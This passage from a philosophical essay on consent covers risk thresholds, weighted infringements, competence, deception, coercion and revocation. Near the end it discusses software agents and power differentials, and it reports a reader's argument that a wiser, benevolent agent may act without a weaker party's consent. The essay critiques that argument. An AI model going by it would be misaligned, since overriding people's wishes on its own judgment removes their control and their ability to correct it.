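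| Drivers | Risk from each driver | Total risk to each bystander | Trips that need consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | None |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | None |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 1,000 | None |

With 10,000 drivers, each bystander bears a thousand times the risk that any one driver could impose without asking. If the town has 20,000 bystanders, the traffic will kill about 20 of them on average, though no driver needed anybody's consent. The same is true if one person makes all 10,000 trips, say 250 a year for forty years. The rule permits each trip on its own, so an agent can impose a large risk without consent by dividing it into small enough pieces.

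The threshold could instead apply to the total risk each bystander bears. The first ten drivers then use up the allowance, and the eleventh needs consent even though she drives the same car along the same road. Whether she may drive depends on what others have already done, which she may be unable to know. Worse, the remaining 9,990 drivers all need the consent of everyone in town, so the paralysis returns.

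Another possibility is to treat the drivers as a group. *Climate Change, Collective Harm and Legitimate Coercion* argues that individuals can be collectively responsible for harm that predictably results from the sum of their acts. This may help show what a government could make drivers do. But a consent rule has to settle what each driver may do, and treating them as a group raises the same problem as in the case of the two shooters, where blaming the pair left it unclear what each man was forbidden to do.

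Thresholds also go wrong when one act endangers many people. In an example from McCarthy, Smith wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour Bloggs will bear a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into the river, a million people will each bear a 1 in a million risk. If consent is required only for risks above 1 in a million, he needs it for the pond but not for the river. Yet the expected number of deaths is 0.00001 for the pond and 1 for the river, so the rule makes it easier for him to choose the option with 100,000 times as many expected deaths. McCarthy thinks that if the pond is impermissible then so is the river, and that the most natural explanation is that the rights of the million people combine. They can combine only if each person has a right against the small risk.

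### Protection that weakens with the harm

Sobel would rather give up the idea that all infringements are equal. He keeps the right against the theft of a pin but makes it weak. He suggests that an infringement that does N units of harm might be permissible only if the act produces at least 20N of social good. You may then take a stranger's tennis racket without asking if you need it to save a life, but not his kidney. Both acts infringe his rights, but only taking the kidney violates them, because it does too little good to be justified.

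McCarthy defends a similar view and shows how to extend it to risk. He multiplies each harm by its probability, so a one in ten chance of a ten-unit harm counts the same as a certain harm of one unit. Put together with Sobel's multiplier, this gives the following condition for acting without consent:

> good produced ≥ 20 × probability of harm × size of harm

(McCarthy himself doesn't name a multiplier, and he allows that no amount of good may be enough to justify some burdens.)

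Suppose a death counts as a million units of harm. The car trip then imposes 0.1 units on each bystander. If it endangers 100 bystanders, it imposes 10 units in total and has to do 200 units of good. Ten thousand such trips have to do two million units of good in total. A risk divided among many drivers or spread over many victims therefore still counts, whereas under the threshold it disappeared. But if the trips are useful enough, each bystander may end up with a 1 in 1,000 risk of death without having agreed to it.

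In *Rescuing Self-Ownership* (2019), according to the Mises Institute article, the political philosopher Nicola Mulkeen objects that Sobel's proposal allows severe harm to a few people as long as the social gain is twenty times greater. It would permit killing one person to save twenty others. The article replies that one could restrict the proposal to trivial infringements. This rules out the killing, but it brings back a line between trivial and serious infringements, which is open to most of the objections to a threshold.

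Sobel concedes that a multiplier of twenty forbids diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one, since this kills one person to save only five. Many people think diverting it is permissible, but a multiplier low enough to allow it might also let someone take the kidney. He suggests, among other options, a higher multiplier for harms that people intend than for harms they merely foresee.

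Mulkeen also objects that the proposal licenses paternalism. If a government required coffee bars to add vitamins to every cup to improve people's health, a customer who hated the idea would surely have a right to refuse, even if the vitamins would do him good. The Mises Institute article agrees, but points out that someone who turns on a lamp at home isn't doing it to benefit the neighbours. One could therefore count only the benefits to people other than the one whose boundary the act crosses. This answers the coffee case, though other people still decide how much weight a person's refusal gets.

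They also have to decide how large N is. If they use an objective standard, Sobel argues, they may do to Joe the thing he minds more because they judge it the less serious of two intrusions, even though the body is Joe's. If they go by how much the owner minds, a man who dreads the light from other people's lamps has strong protection against it, while a man who cares little about his religious freedom has little protection for it, even though he hasn't consented to any interference. Either way, the parties need a common scale for harms and social goods, so the rule is no longer minimal in content. Agents who share no values are also the least likely to agree on that scale.

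Consent also becomes only one of two things that can make an infringement permissible. The other is that the infringement does enough good. McCarthy softens this by keeping a duty to ask. Suppose you are away on holiday and I suddenly need a little of a drug you own to save my life. I may take it, but if I could easily have reached you, I ought to have asked first. Similarly, the woman with the stove does not have to ask everyone in town, but a man who plans a bonfire under one neighbour's window should at least ask her first.

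### Elbow room

The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack argues that people have rights over themselves so that they can live in their own chosen way. If every minor intrusion infringed those rights, people could do almost nothing. Mack concludes that we should read each person's rights as leaving others some elbow room. In Hohfeld's terms, nobody's claims may be so wide that other people have hardly any privileges left to use. On this view, Premise 1 is false, because the right that the woman's smoke supposedly infringed does not extend that far.

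This avoids weighing one person's harm against other people's benefits, but someone still has to decide how much room is enough. Mulkeen, who thinks her proposal fits well with Mack's, adds that the liberties must be equal, since otherwise one person's use of them could take up all of another's. Her test is whether people had a reasonable alternative, because they are not responsible for wrongdoing if they had none. Nobody can live without producing some contamination, such as the carbon dioxide we breathe out and the germs we spread when we talk.

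The test works well for breathing and for a stove in a freezing house. It is less clear about a Sunday drive for pleasure, since the driver could stay at home. Mulkeen wants to protect a normal life, not just survival, and the Mises Institute article objects that what counts as normal depends largely on social convention. Mack's reading adds no duties, so the rule still demands little, but it makes the rule's content larger because people have to agree on what an ordinary life includes before they can know where anyone's rights end. Agents with very different bodies may find it hard to agree if one cannot live without doing things the other cannot stand.

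### Social practice

Some philosophers accept the dependence on convention. Christmas (2023), in *Pollution and Natural Rights*, argues that we can't settle what counts as harmful interference with a social group's activities, and therefore which pollution violates rights, without knowing how the group understands those activities. Campers, for example, regard woodsmoke as part of camping, so a campfire doesn't interfere with what the people in the next tent are doing. The same smoke drifting over a vineyard could spoil the grapes. On this view, measuring the smoke isn't enough to tell whether it violates rights. Property law fits this idea fairly well. Schmidtz (2018) observes in *Property* that Anglo-American law has always limited owners' rights in various ways, including easements and nuisance laws.

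However, a libertarian who appeals to practice may have to accept conclusions she rejects. Sobel points out that our existing idea of property also allows some redistributive taxation, which most defenders of self-ownership regard as a violation of rights. If they treat custom as decisive about smoke, they can't ignore it about taxes. Customs can also be bad. *Property Rights and Air Pollution*, published by the Cato Institute, challenges the authority of custom with the example of a tribe whose custom requires the murder of everyone over six feet tall.

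Strangers may share no practice, which is the more serious difficulty for a consent rule among them. If the campers and the wine grower belong to different groups, each group's understanding of its own activities leads to a different answer about the smoke. Appealing to practice keeps the rule short only because the practice supplies the content that the wording leaves out. Christmas does not claim to have a full solution.

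### Risks that come to nothing

Most risks never materialise. Suppose that X aims a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at Y, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and Y never finds out. Judged by the outcome, X has crossed no boundary, because no bullet entered Y's body, and has done no harm, because Y is no worse off than if X had stayed at home. So X didn't need Y's consent, whether the rule requires consent for crossing boundaries or for doing harm. Railton worried that such rules would be too lax in this way.

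If imposing a risk broke the consent rule only when harm resulted, the rule would excuse every driver who gets home without hitting anyone, but, as Sobel observes, it would then be hard to explain why people may not play Russian roulette with us against our will. It would also not excuse the woman with the stove, because her smoke does reach other people.

McCarthy argues that we have a right that others not impose risks of harm on us, which he calls the Risk Thesis. He assumes that whether an act is permissible depends on its expected consequences and not on how it turns out, although he grants that there is a lot to be said for the opposite view. If two people impose the same risk in otherwise identical circumstances and only one causes an injury, then either both acted permissibly or neither did. On this view, someone who plays Russian roulette on another person wrongs them even if the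 chamber is empty. McCarthy doesn't think we need a separate right against being harmed, since a harm that is certain is a risk with a probability of one.

His assumption suits a consent rule, because people have to ask for consent before they act. X knows the odds before he pulls the trigger, but not where the bullet is. If the need for consent depended on the outcome, X would find out only after firing whether he should have asked.

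One objection is that equal risks don't always seem equally wrong. McCarthy imagines two men who each impose a one in a million risk of death on Jones. One goes for a Sunday drive past Jones's home, and the other plays Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chamber gun. Both men get the same pleasure, but many people would condemn only the second. Sobel explains the contrast between roulette and flying by the greater social good that planes do, but that can't explain this case, because the benefits are the same. McCarthy suggests that people with this intuition are responding to the men's intentions, and that a theory of rights can take those into account.

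Another objection is that it sounds absurd to say the driver has infringed Jones's right just by driving past. McCarthy suspects it sounds absurd only because we are used to thinking of rights as absolute. If a little good is enough to justify a tiny infringement, the driver has infringed Jones's right without wronging him. But this answer depends on weighing the good against the risk, so a consent rule that covered risks and allowed no such weighing would forbid both the roulette and the Sunday drive.

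## How consent is given and what makes it invalid

A driver cannot ask everyone she passes for permission, but a surgeon can ask her patient and a neighbour can ask to borrow your car, so a consent rule requires them to ask. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, argues that valid consent cancels a duty owed to the consenter, so the act no longer wrongs that person, though it may still wrong other people. In his main example, two surgeons have consensual sex when they are both supposed to be saving a patient called Zack. Neither surgeon wrongs the other, but both seriously wrong Zack.

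Some duties that remain after consent may be owed to nobody in particular. Even if the owner of a great painting consents to its destruction, the person who burns it may still violate a general duty to respect great art.

Someone who consents to an act may still have a complaint about it. Healey imagines a patient who agrees to let a surgeon perform either of two procedures. The surgeon thinks the first is much more likely to help him, but performs the second. The patient's consent released her from her duty not to cut him open, but not from her duty of care to choose the procedure she reasonably believed best for him.

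Healey rejects a rival account by Michelle Dempsey, who holds that A needs B's consent when at least one of the reasons against an act comes from B's well-being. Consent then permits A to disregard those reasons. If B agrees to a punch, A may disregard B's pain. Healey objects that Dempsey overlooks the special structure of reasons that come from rights. A's nap in B's empty house seems to illustrate the problem. The nap doesn't affect B's well-being, so on Dempsey's view it is hard to see why A needed his consent. On Healey's view, B has a claim that A keep out, and only B's consent would have cancelled A's matching duty, however the nap affected him.

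Consent can also matter when it doesn't make an act permissible. In *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, Enoch (2024) points out that someone who thinks boxing is too harmful to be permissible can still think a punch in the ring is less wrong than the same punch thrown at an unsuspecting stranger.

### A state of mind or a signal

Philosophers disagree about what a person has to do in order to consent. Two cases bring out the disagreement:

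- The silent owner. B is happy for A to borrow his bicycle but has never said so. A takes it without asking.
- The reluctant customer. B's friends are watching, so he says yes to a tattoo that he doesn't want. A, the tattooist, has no reason to doubt him.

On the mental-state view, B consents by forming a certain state of mind, and telling A merely informs her that he has already consented. Defenders of this view disagree about which state of mind is required. According to *The Case for Consent Pluralism* (Keiser 2022), Heidi Hurd thinks B must intend that A do the act, while Larry Alexander thinks B must waive his right to complain. On the behavioural view, B must also communicate his state of mind to A, or at least try to.

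Those who think consent requires communication compare it with the power to promise. Promising creates a duty and consent removes one, so if a promise must be communicated, perhaps consent must be too. Those who think consent needs only a decision compare it with the power to abandon property, which an owner can do just by deciding to give it up. In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo (2022) replies that both comparisons assume the answer, because one must already know whether consent resembles promising or abandonment.

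Renzo asks instead why the power to consent is valuable. He thinks it gives people control over what others owe them, which helps them live as they wish. If consent worked only when the other person understood the message, a spam filter could take away that control by blocking the message. Requiring only an attempt to communicate solves this problem, but Renzo has a counterexample to that version too. A father sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from the father's car. He can't reach his son and doesn't want him to become a thief, so he mentally waives his claim to the money. Renzo thinks the son then doesn't steal from his father, though he still treats him disrespectfully by not asking.

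Renzo admits that not everyone will share this intuition. He thinks full consent requires both the right state of mind in the consenter and some sensitivity to it in the other person. Without that sensitivity, the consent is "defective", and the other person may still owe an apology or an explanation.

Keiser thinks both sides wrongly assume that consent is a single thing. In matters such as sex, A has a duty to B not to act against B's wishes, and a second duty not to run an unjustified risk of doing so. B's state of mind removes the first duty, and B's words or gestures can remove the second.

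| Account | The silent owner | The reluctant customer |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state only | B has consented | B has not consented, if consent means not being opposed |
| Signal only | B has not consented | B has consented |
| Mental state and signal | B has not consented | B has not consented, if consent means not being opposed |
| Renzo | B's consent is defective | B has not consented, if he lacks the required state of mind |
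| Keiser | A respects B's wishes but may run an unjustified risk of violating them | A goes against B's wishes without running an unjustified risk |

Alexander, Hurd and Westen defend the mental-state view by separating wrongdoing from culpability. Suppose Sam has sex with Sue although he thinks there is a significant risk that she isn't consenting. If she is consenting, they say, Sam is culpable, and a court might punish him for an attempt, but he does not wrong Sue. Keiser replies that running the risk itself wrongs her, just as firing a partly loaded gun at someone's head wrongs that person. McCarthy's view of risk gives a reason to side with Keiser.

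The case of the reluctant customer is harder because whether he consented depends on which state of mind counts as consent. He would rather not have the tattoo, but he may still have decided to permit it, as people often do with things they dislike, such as having a tooth pulled. If consent is a decision to waive a claim, his yes may be valid. If he said yes without deciding to permit the tattoo, then on Keiser's view the tattooist has wronged him, although she is not to blame.

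Keiser's account gives plausible verdicts on both cases, but it replaces one duty with two, which makes the consent rule less minimal. Strangers can follow the second duty more easily than the first. A may have no idea what B is thinking, particularly if B's mind is very unlike her own, but she can learn which of B's signals mean yes.

### Competence

Consent is invalid if the person who gives it is unable to make the decision. According to Manson's *The Scope of Consent*, the consenter must understand that she has the power to permit, what she is doing when she uses it, and something about the act and the person she permits to do it. How much she must understand depends on the decision. A woman with dementia might be competent to let a neighbour into her house but not to agree to major surgery. One might also hold that she is competent to accept or refuse treatment when little is at stake,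 but not when refusing would threaten her life.

Requiring a higher standard of competence when the stakes are higher is risky for a consent rule. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion she needs to survive. If her doctors set a higher standard because they think refusing is a disaster, they are partly using their own view of what is good for her to decide whether her refusal counts. She might think accepting would be the disaster. Testing whether she can understand and make the choice avoids this problem, although someone still has to assess her.

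Refusing takes less than consenting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood the medical facts, when there is no time to correct him. His refusal is uninformed, but medical practice still forbids doctors to strap him to the bed and operate. A consent rule explains why. The doctors' duty not to cut him open existed before anyone asked him anything, and only valid consent could have removed it. (Whether someone else may decide for a person who cannot decide at all is a separate matter.)

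### Information

Nobody knows everything about the acts she permits, so the rule needs some account of how much she has to know. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, argue that the consenter needs to grasp only three points:

1. that what she is doing counts as consenting,
2. how to say yes or no so that it takes effect, and
3. which act the other person wants permission for.

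The third item is the difficult one, because any act can be described in endless ways. A blood test can be described as "doing something to someone's body", or as moving a steel cylinder in a certain direction at three kilometres an hour. Millum and Bromwich choose the description by asking what the consent would change. The patient has a claim against anyone putting a needle in his arm and removing his blood, so he has to understand that the doctor proposes to do that. If he thinks she wants to "draw" his blood in pencil, his agreement doesn't permit her to use a needle. By the same reasoning, someone who has never had sex can validly consent to it without knowing what it will feel like, since he knows how and where his partner proposes to touch him.

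In a harder case, Vincent agrees to let Dr Al-Bishi insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. She has offered to show him the equipment, and the form he signed describes the needle accurately. But Vincent is squeamish and doesn't look. He imagines the thin needle used in blood tests, and would have refused if he had known how thick this one was.

Millum and Bromwich reject two simple tests of whether Vincent understood. If both people had to picture the same thing, communication would almost never succeed. A man who gets a text from a friend saying that she is waiting outside in her car has understood it, even if he expects a red Corvette and finds a white Mini. But if the needle only had to fit the literal meaning of the word, Vincent would have agreed to a gramophone needle. They instead use the philosopher H. P. Grice's account of how speakers convey more than their words literally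 mean, because each assumes that the other is being cooperative. On this account, Vincent and his doctor share an understanding of whatever she meant to convey and he took her to convey. In a clinic, that excludes gramophone needles. Whether it includes thick medical needles depends on how specific the word "needle" is in that setting.

Other views set stricter conditions for valid consent. Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer, agrees to join an early trial of an experimental vaccine after his oncologist carefully explains the risks. When she asks a week later whether the risks worry him, he replies that the vaccine must be safe because she is a doctor. On the three-item account, this mistake need not invalidate his consent if he knew what she would inject and that he could refuse. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, requires that people know enough to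 make "an understanding and enlightened decision", and Miguel seems not to. Some philosophers think people like him have not really authorised anything, while others think it is enough that they had a fair opportunity to understand.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three legal standards for what doctors must disclose:

| Standard | What the doctor must mention | What the doctor needs to know |
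|---|---|---|
| Professional | Whatever doctors in the field usually mention | The customs of the profession |
| Reasonable person | Whatever a reasonable patient would find pertinent | What counts as reasonable |
| Individual | Whatever this patient would find pertinent, given her own idea of a good life | What this patient cares about |

Agents with different values may not share a profession or an idea of what is reasonable. The individual standard respects their differences, but a stranger would find it hard to meet. A needs to know less about B to satisfy the three-item requirement, so it fits better with a rule that is minimal in content, but it gives Miguel little protection. One could keep the requirement and add a separate duty to explain again on discovering that someone has misunderstood a serious risk. The doctor would then wrong Miguel by staying silent, even though Miguel's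 consent was valid. This would protect Miguel better, although the rule would then demand more than leaving people alone.

### Scope and deception

Manson distinguishes the content of an act of consent from its scope. Suppose someone threatens to kill you unless you sign a form saying that he may take your motorbike. The content of your consent is that he may take it, but the scope is empty because signing under that threat doesn't permit him to do anything.

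Even when consent is valid, people can be unsure how far it extends. Consent covers kinds of act, so a friend who has your permission to borrow your camera may collect it whatever tie he is wearing. A volunteer who gives tissue to a biobank, which stores samples for research, can permit future studies that nobody has thought of yet, but this doesn't permit the biobank to pass her data to insurance companies. Other limits are vaguer, such as how long consent lasts. Manson imagines a man who asks to kiss a woman and runs out of the room as soon as she says yes. Most people would probably say that he may still kiss her if he returns after a quick trip round the block but not after twenty years, though she never said when her permission would end.

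What a person consents to depends partly on what she intends to permit. If an intruder enters a woman's room in the dark and she has sex with him believing he is her partner, he acts without her consent, because she intended to permit only her partner. But a person can permit an act without having every feature of it in mind. A patient who agrees to a blood test permits the doctor to use a syringe made in Scotland, even if she has no idea where it comes from. It would also be too strict to treat consent as invalid whenever the person would have refused had she known all the facts. In another of Manson's examples, a woman has casual sex with a man who wrongly takes it as a sign of commitment and pesters her for weeks. Her consent was valid even though she would have refused had she known.

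Deception can affect consent in two ways. Suppose the tattooist promises her customer plant-based ink but secretly uses another kind. He agreed only to a tattoo in plant-based ink, so the tattoo she gives him falls outside the scope of his consent. Now suppose she uses the promised ink but falsely claims to have tattooed a famous singer, and he would have left if he had known the truth. He got the tattoo they discussed. If her lie invalidates his consent because it influenced his decision, she had no more right to pierce his skin than in the first case. If only scope matters, she deceived him but did nothing to his body that he hadn't permitted.

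Hohfeld's condition for contracts, that nobody wilfully misrepresent anything important, would require the parties to agree on what is important. Letting the consenter set the terms is one way to avoid this. If the customer says he will accept a tattoo only from someone who has worked on the singer, a lie about the singer takes the tattoo outside the scope of his consent. But this doesn't help him with facts he never thought to ask about.

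Deception can invalidate consent in cases where ignorance alone would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that volunteers can give informed consent to a drug whose side effects no one has discovered yet. If the researchers know the side effects and hide them, the consent is invalid, even though the volunteers know just as little. The difference is how the researchers have treated them. So a consent rule has to include some ban on deceit, at least when people ask for consent.

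### Tacit, presumed and hypothetical consent

Consent is express when someone gives it in speech or writing. It is tacit when someone stays silent in a situation where, by convention, silence means yes. For example, a patient who doesn't protest when a nurse approaches with a syringe has tacitly consented to the injection.

Tacit consent is real consent only if the silent person knows that silence will be taken as consent and can easily refuse. Locke's political theory is a famous example of applying the idea too broadly. He held that people are subject to a society's laws only if they consent, but that they consent tacitly just by living there. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, reports the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's objection that this makes consent meaningless, because the state governs those who do not consent exactly as it governs those who do.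 Silence is also a poor signal between strangers, who may not share a convention about what it means.

Doctors appeal to presumed consent when they treat an unconscious patient whose wishes they have no time to discover. Some governments appeal to it when they allow surgeons to take organs from anyone who did not opt out before dying. The phrase can mean that the person presumably has consented. Critics call this a fiction, since someone who carries no card refusing organ donation may never have thought about it. The phrase can also refer to hypothetical consent, meaning that the person presumably would have consented if she had been able to decide.

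A consent rule loses its point if it treats hypothetical consent as equivalent to actual consent. If a barber may cut a sleeping passenger's hair because the passenger would have agreed, then a barber who is a good judge of what passengers would say seems to have no reason to ask those who are awake, and his estimate would replace their decisions. The rule can accept express consent, and tacit consent under the two conditions above. It can accept presumed consent only as a guess that someone has actually consented, which may be wrong.

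When a patient is unconscious, it is clearer to list emergencies as an exception to the rule than to say that she consented. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that one can defend an opt-out system for organ donation without mentioning consent, by pointing to the huge benefit to recipients and the much smaller harm to the dead. But this defence compares benefits with harms, which a rule with minimal content was supposed to avoid.

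### Threats and offers

Valid consent must also be voluntary. On the usual philosophical definition, which the encyclopedia attributes to Alan Wertheimer, A coerces B roughly if she threatens that refusing will leave him seriously worse off than he is or should be. Medical practice is stricter, since a threat of even slight pain would invalidate a patient's consent. If a doctor asks her own patient to join her study, and he has good reason to fear worse care if he declines, his consent is usually treated as invalid even though she never threatened him.

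The words "is or should be" in the definition name two different baselines, which can give opposite answers. Enoch contrasts a drug company with a thief. In the first case, you need a medicine to survive, and the company will give it to you only if you pay. You agree, and your consent seems valid. In the second, a thief steals your medicine and will return it only if you pay. Your consent is seriously flawed. But in both cases you have no medicine when you receive the proposal, so it would leave you better off than you are at that moment.

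A different baseline, how things would have gone without the other person, seems to count too many proposals as threats. It counts the thief's proposal as a threat because without him you would still have your medicine. But if a shopper buys the last packet just before you reach the counter and offers to sell it to you for twice the price, you would have had the medicine without him too. He may be greedy, but most people wouldn't say that he has coerced you. The difference is that the thief took medicine that was already yours.

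| Proposal | Compared with your situation when you hear it | Compared with your situation without the other person | Compared with what you are entitled to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company | Offer | Offer | Offer, if the medicine belongs to the company |
| Shopper | Offer | Threat | Offer, if he bought it fairly |
| Thief | Offer | Threat | Threat |

Only the last column matches the usual judgments, and it depends on who has a right to what. Someone who thinks dying people have a right to any medicine that would save them will see a threat in all three rows. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a sale and accept the same consent rule, yet disagree about whether the buyer validly consented.

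A consent rule supplies part of the baseline itself. If A says she will break B's arm unless he signs, she threatens something the rule already forbids, so B needs no further theory to know that this is a threat. If A instead threatens to withhold something, such as a medicine or a job, the rule doesn't settle the case until the parties have agreed who owns it or who owes it. That agreement can't get all its authority from earlier consent, because whether the earlier consent was voluntary would depend on a still earlier baseline. Some entitlements must therefore come from something other than consent.

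### Coercion by a third party

Sometimes the person who makes the threat is not the one who receives the consent. In Enoch's examples, Badguy threatens to beat up Goodguy. If Goodguy pays Badguy to leave him alone, Goodguy's consent is invalid and the money still belongs to him. If he hires a bodyguard instead, the bodyguard has surely earned his fee. Badguy's threat caused both payments, which suggests that whether a threat invalidates consent can depend on who gets the money.

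The puzzle matters because many people consent under conditions that someone else has unjustly created. If any background injustice invalidated consent, very little real-world consent would be valid.

One answer is that consent can be valid towards one person and invalid towards another. Enoch thinks this is on the right track but mostly renames the puzzle without explaining why this happens. His explanation is that people always consent to one thing rather than another. Goodguy consents to paying rather than being beaten, but never to paying rather than keeping his money and being left in peace. Whether a payment is valid depends on which comparison matters, and Enoch says this depends on which options Goodguy is entitled to have from the person he pays.

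| Who gets the money | What Goodguy is entitled to from that person | Is his consent valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Badguy | To keep his money and not be beaten up | No |
| A bodyguard with no link to Badguy | Nothing that bears on the threat | Yes |
| A bodyguard who works with Badguy | To keep his money and not be beaten up | No |
| A bystander whom Badguy has told Goodguy to pay, and who doesn't know of the threat | Nothing that bears on the threat | Yes |
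| The same bystander, if he knows of the threat | That he hold the money and return it when the danger has passed | No |

For a bodyguard with no link to Badguy, the threat is part of the circumstances, like an approaching storm. Enoch is less sure about the ignorant bystander. If Goodguy comes back that evening and explains, the bystander should return the money, but Enoch compares this to returning found money. Having to return it doesn't show that the bystander was wrong to accept it.

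Enoch applies the same reasoning to sweatshop workers. They may validly consent to work there rather than be unemployed, but they have not consented to work there rather than live in a fairer economy. Whether a customer can rely on their consent depends partly on whether the workers have a right against that particular customer to something better.

This solves the puzzle, but only by relying on a detailed account of what each person owes every other person. The knowing bystander is the most awkward case for a minimal rule because he has threatened nobody. Goodguy's consent fails because the bystander owes him the small service of looking after the money and returning it. If people owed each other nothing beyond being left alone, the bystander could keep the money. A consent rule that adopts Enoch's verdict therefore includes at least one positive duty, and it must specify how much trouble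 the bystander has to take.

### Consensual wrongs

It is also tempting to handle abuses of power by declaring the weaker person's consent invalid. Rees and Ichikawa (2024), in *Sexual Agency and Sexual Wrongs*, argue that this is often a mistake. They imagine Taylor, a twenty-year-old student who becomes infatuated with Gregory, her married professor. He notices and encourages it, mixing personal messages with his comments on her work. Eventually she kisses him, and they have a secret affair. They think that Gregory seriously wrongs Taylor and that universities have good reason to ban such relationships. But they also think that Taylor may fully consent. (They make a similar argument about adults who exploit teenagers below the age of consent. Canadian law, they point out, says that a child's consent is no defence, which is different from saying that the child did not consent.)

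Rees and Ichikawa argue that people who say a student cannot consent to sex with her professor don't seem to mean it quite seriously. Sex without consent is rape, but supporters of a ban rarely call for courts to try such professors for sexual assault. They also object to the effect on Taylor. If the only possible wrong is a lack of consent, she must either think that Gregory did not wrong her or see herself as someone who was unable to decide. Rees and Ichikawa call the second option "agential demotion" and count it as a further harm to her.

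One objection is that Taylor is the best judge of her own relationship, and she thinks it is fine. Rees and Ichikawa reply that people are good judges of whether they consent, and are usually right when they conclude that someone has mistreated them, but are much less reliable when they conclude that he hasn't. Victims of manipulation often don't recognise it until much later. Another objection is that a student may be attracted to an idealised figure she has created, and so never agreed to sex with the actual man. But if that invalidated consent, many love affairs between equals would be non-consensual too.

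The dispute is partly about words, as Rees and Ichikawa acknowledge, since one could define consent more strictly so that Taylor's agreement doesn't count. The consent rule would then forbid Gregory's conduct, but this would mean treating Taylor as unable to give permission. If her consent is valid, the rule does not forbid his conduct, because it forbids only what the other person has not agreed to. His wrong must then be the breach of some other duty, which might be a duty he owes Taylor as her teacher not to use his position in this way. Healey's surgeon, who has her patient's permission for the worse procedure, is in a similar position.

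### Unequal power between unlike agents

Singh applies the analysis of consent to software agents that act for people. For example, if an app that shares Alice's photos posts one of her with friends, it affects their privacy, so it should get their consent first. Singh sorts the conditions of valid consent into three groups. As a social act, consent must be observable and free. As a mental act, it requires capacity, attention and true beliefs. In its social setting, it must break no applicable norm, and the person who receives it must neither mislead nor subjugate the consenter. He contrasts valid consent with "notice and choice", the common practice of telling users what a company will do with their data and asking them to click a button. Users click because the terms are complicated and they have no power to change them. Singh leaves open how an agent could check the conditions he lists.

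Great differences in power can undermine consent even when the stronger party means well. Kumar (2024), in *Consent across power differentials*, asks how you can respect the wishes of someone you have a lot of control over. His example is a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings. She can get almost any answer by choosing the setting, perhaps without intending to. Kumar argues more generally that you can manipulate any sign you might use to check whether you are respecting such a person's wishes.

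Suppose A can put a proposal to B in ten honest ways and knows that only one of them would get him to agree. She uses that one. B is competent and understands the proposal, and A has neither lied to him nor threatened him, so his consent is valid by the usual tests. But A knew he would agree before she asked, and she could have gotten a refusal by asking in another way. Doctors already face a mild form of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who puts the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis, and describes the extent to which such techniques invalidate consent as a recent question.

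Kumar lists several sources of this kind of power, including physical force, allies, intelligence, speed and private knowledge. He finds it in people's dealings with children, animals and people with cognitive disabilities. Good intentions alone do not remove it. One reader of his post remarked that when powerful people dislike flatterers, their flatterers just hide the flattery as well.

Another reader replied that a much wiser and benevolent agent should sometimes act without a weaker agent's consent, if the weaker agent would have agreed with a better understanding. This is hypothetical consent again, and it is especially hard to check here because the weaker agent cannot tell whether a wiser version of himself would have agreed. He has to take the stronger agent's word for it.

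Kumar suspects that the only true solution may be to reduce the differences in power and make decisions jointly, though he doubts that those differences can be removed completely. He also considers the possibility that wishes are not definite enough to be what we should respect, in which case a consent rule would have nothing firm to protect. He does not claim to have a complete answer, but he thinks that asking once and then acting is too simple a model, because the weaker party also needs room to object later, notice what they missed, and change their mind.

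## How consent is withdrawn

A tattoo customer can revoke his consent halfway through, and the tattooist must then stop. Philosophers disagree about what he has to do to take it back. It might be enough that

- he silently decides he doesn't want any more,
- he tells her to stop or pulls his arm away, or
- he tells her to stop while his mind is as sound as it had to be when he consented.

If consent is only a state of mind, a silent decision is enough to withdraw it. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) defend this view of consent in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*. If they are right, the tattooist presumably wrongs the customer by carrying on after he has changed his mind, even if she has no way of knowing.

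Strangers can judge whether someone has withdrawn consent only by what he says and does. It is harder to decide whether "stop" withdraws consent when the person who says it is terrified, in agony or temporarily out of his mind.

### The canyon swing

In *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, the philosopher Angela Sun (2025) discusses a video that spread online in 2013. A woman named Jessica stands at the edge of a cliff, about to make a hundred-metre bungee jump. Her boyfriend Clayton repeatedly counts down from five, but she can't do it. She says she no longer wants to jump and doesn't want him to push her. He assures her that he won't, then pushes her and bursts out laughing.

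In a later interview, Jessica said that she had told Clayton earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and that she was glad he did. She had expected to change her mind on the cliff and had wanted him to ignore it. Sun argues that he still wronged her, because nobody can give that kind of consent.

Her conclusion covers only consent to what others do to our bodies, and only where the stakes are high. It doesn't apply to brushing past someone on a crowded bus. She also assumes that people give and revoke consent by communicating, though she thinks her argument would also work if consent were a state of mind.

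Her first argument is about information:

1. Consent to a high-stakes act on one's body is valid only if it is sufficiently informed.
2. A person has to know more when the stakes are higher, and making consent irrevocable raises the stakes.
3. To know enough for irrevocable consent, she would have to know how she will feel when the time comes, as well as what the act involves.
4. People cannot know that much about their future selves.
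5. Therefore, irrevocable consent is not valid.

To illustrate the second premise, Sun points out that you think harder about buying a sweater if the shop doesn't take returns. For the third, she imagines a designer who offers you a dress for a gala in a year. Even if you know everything about the dress, you may not be in a position to promise to wear it unaltered, because by then you might be pregnant or have different taste.

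Sun thinks Jessica's consent worked as ordinary consent until she revoked it. So if she had frozen on the edge without objecting, Clayton could have relied on what she had told him that morning.

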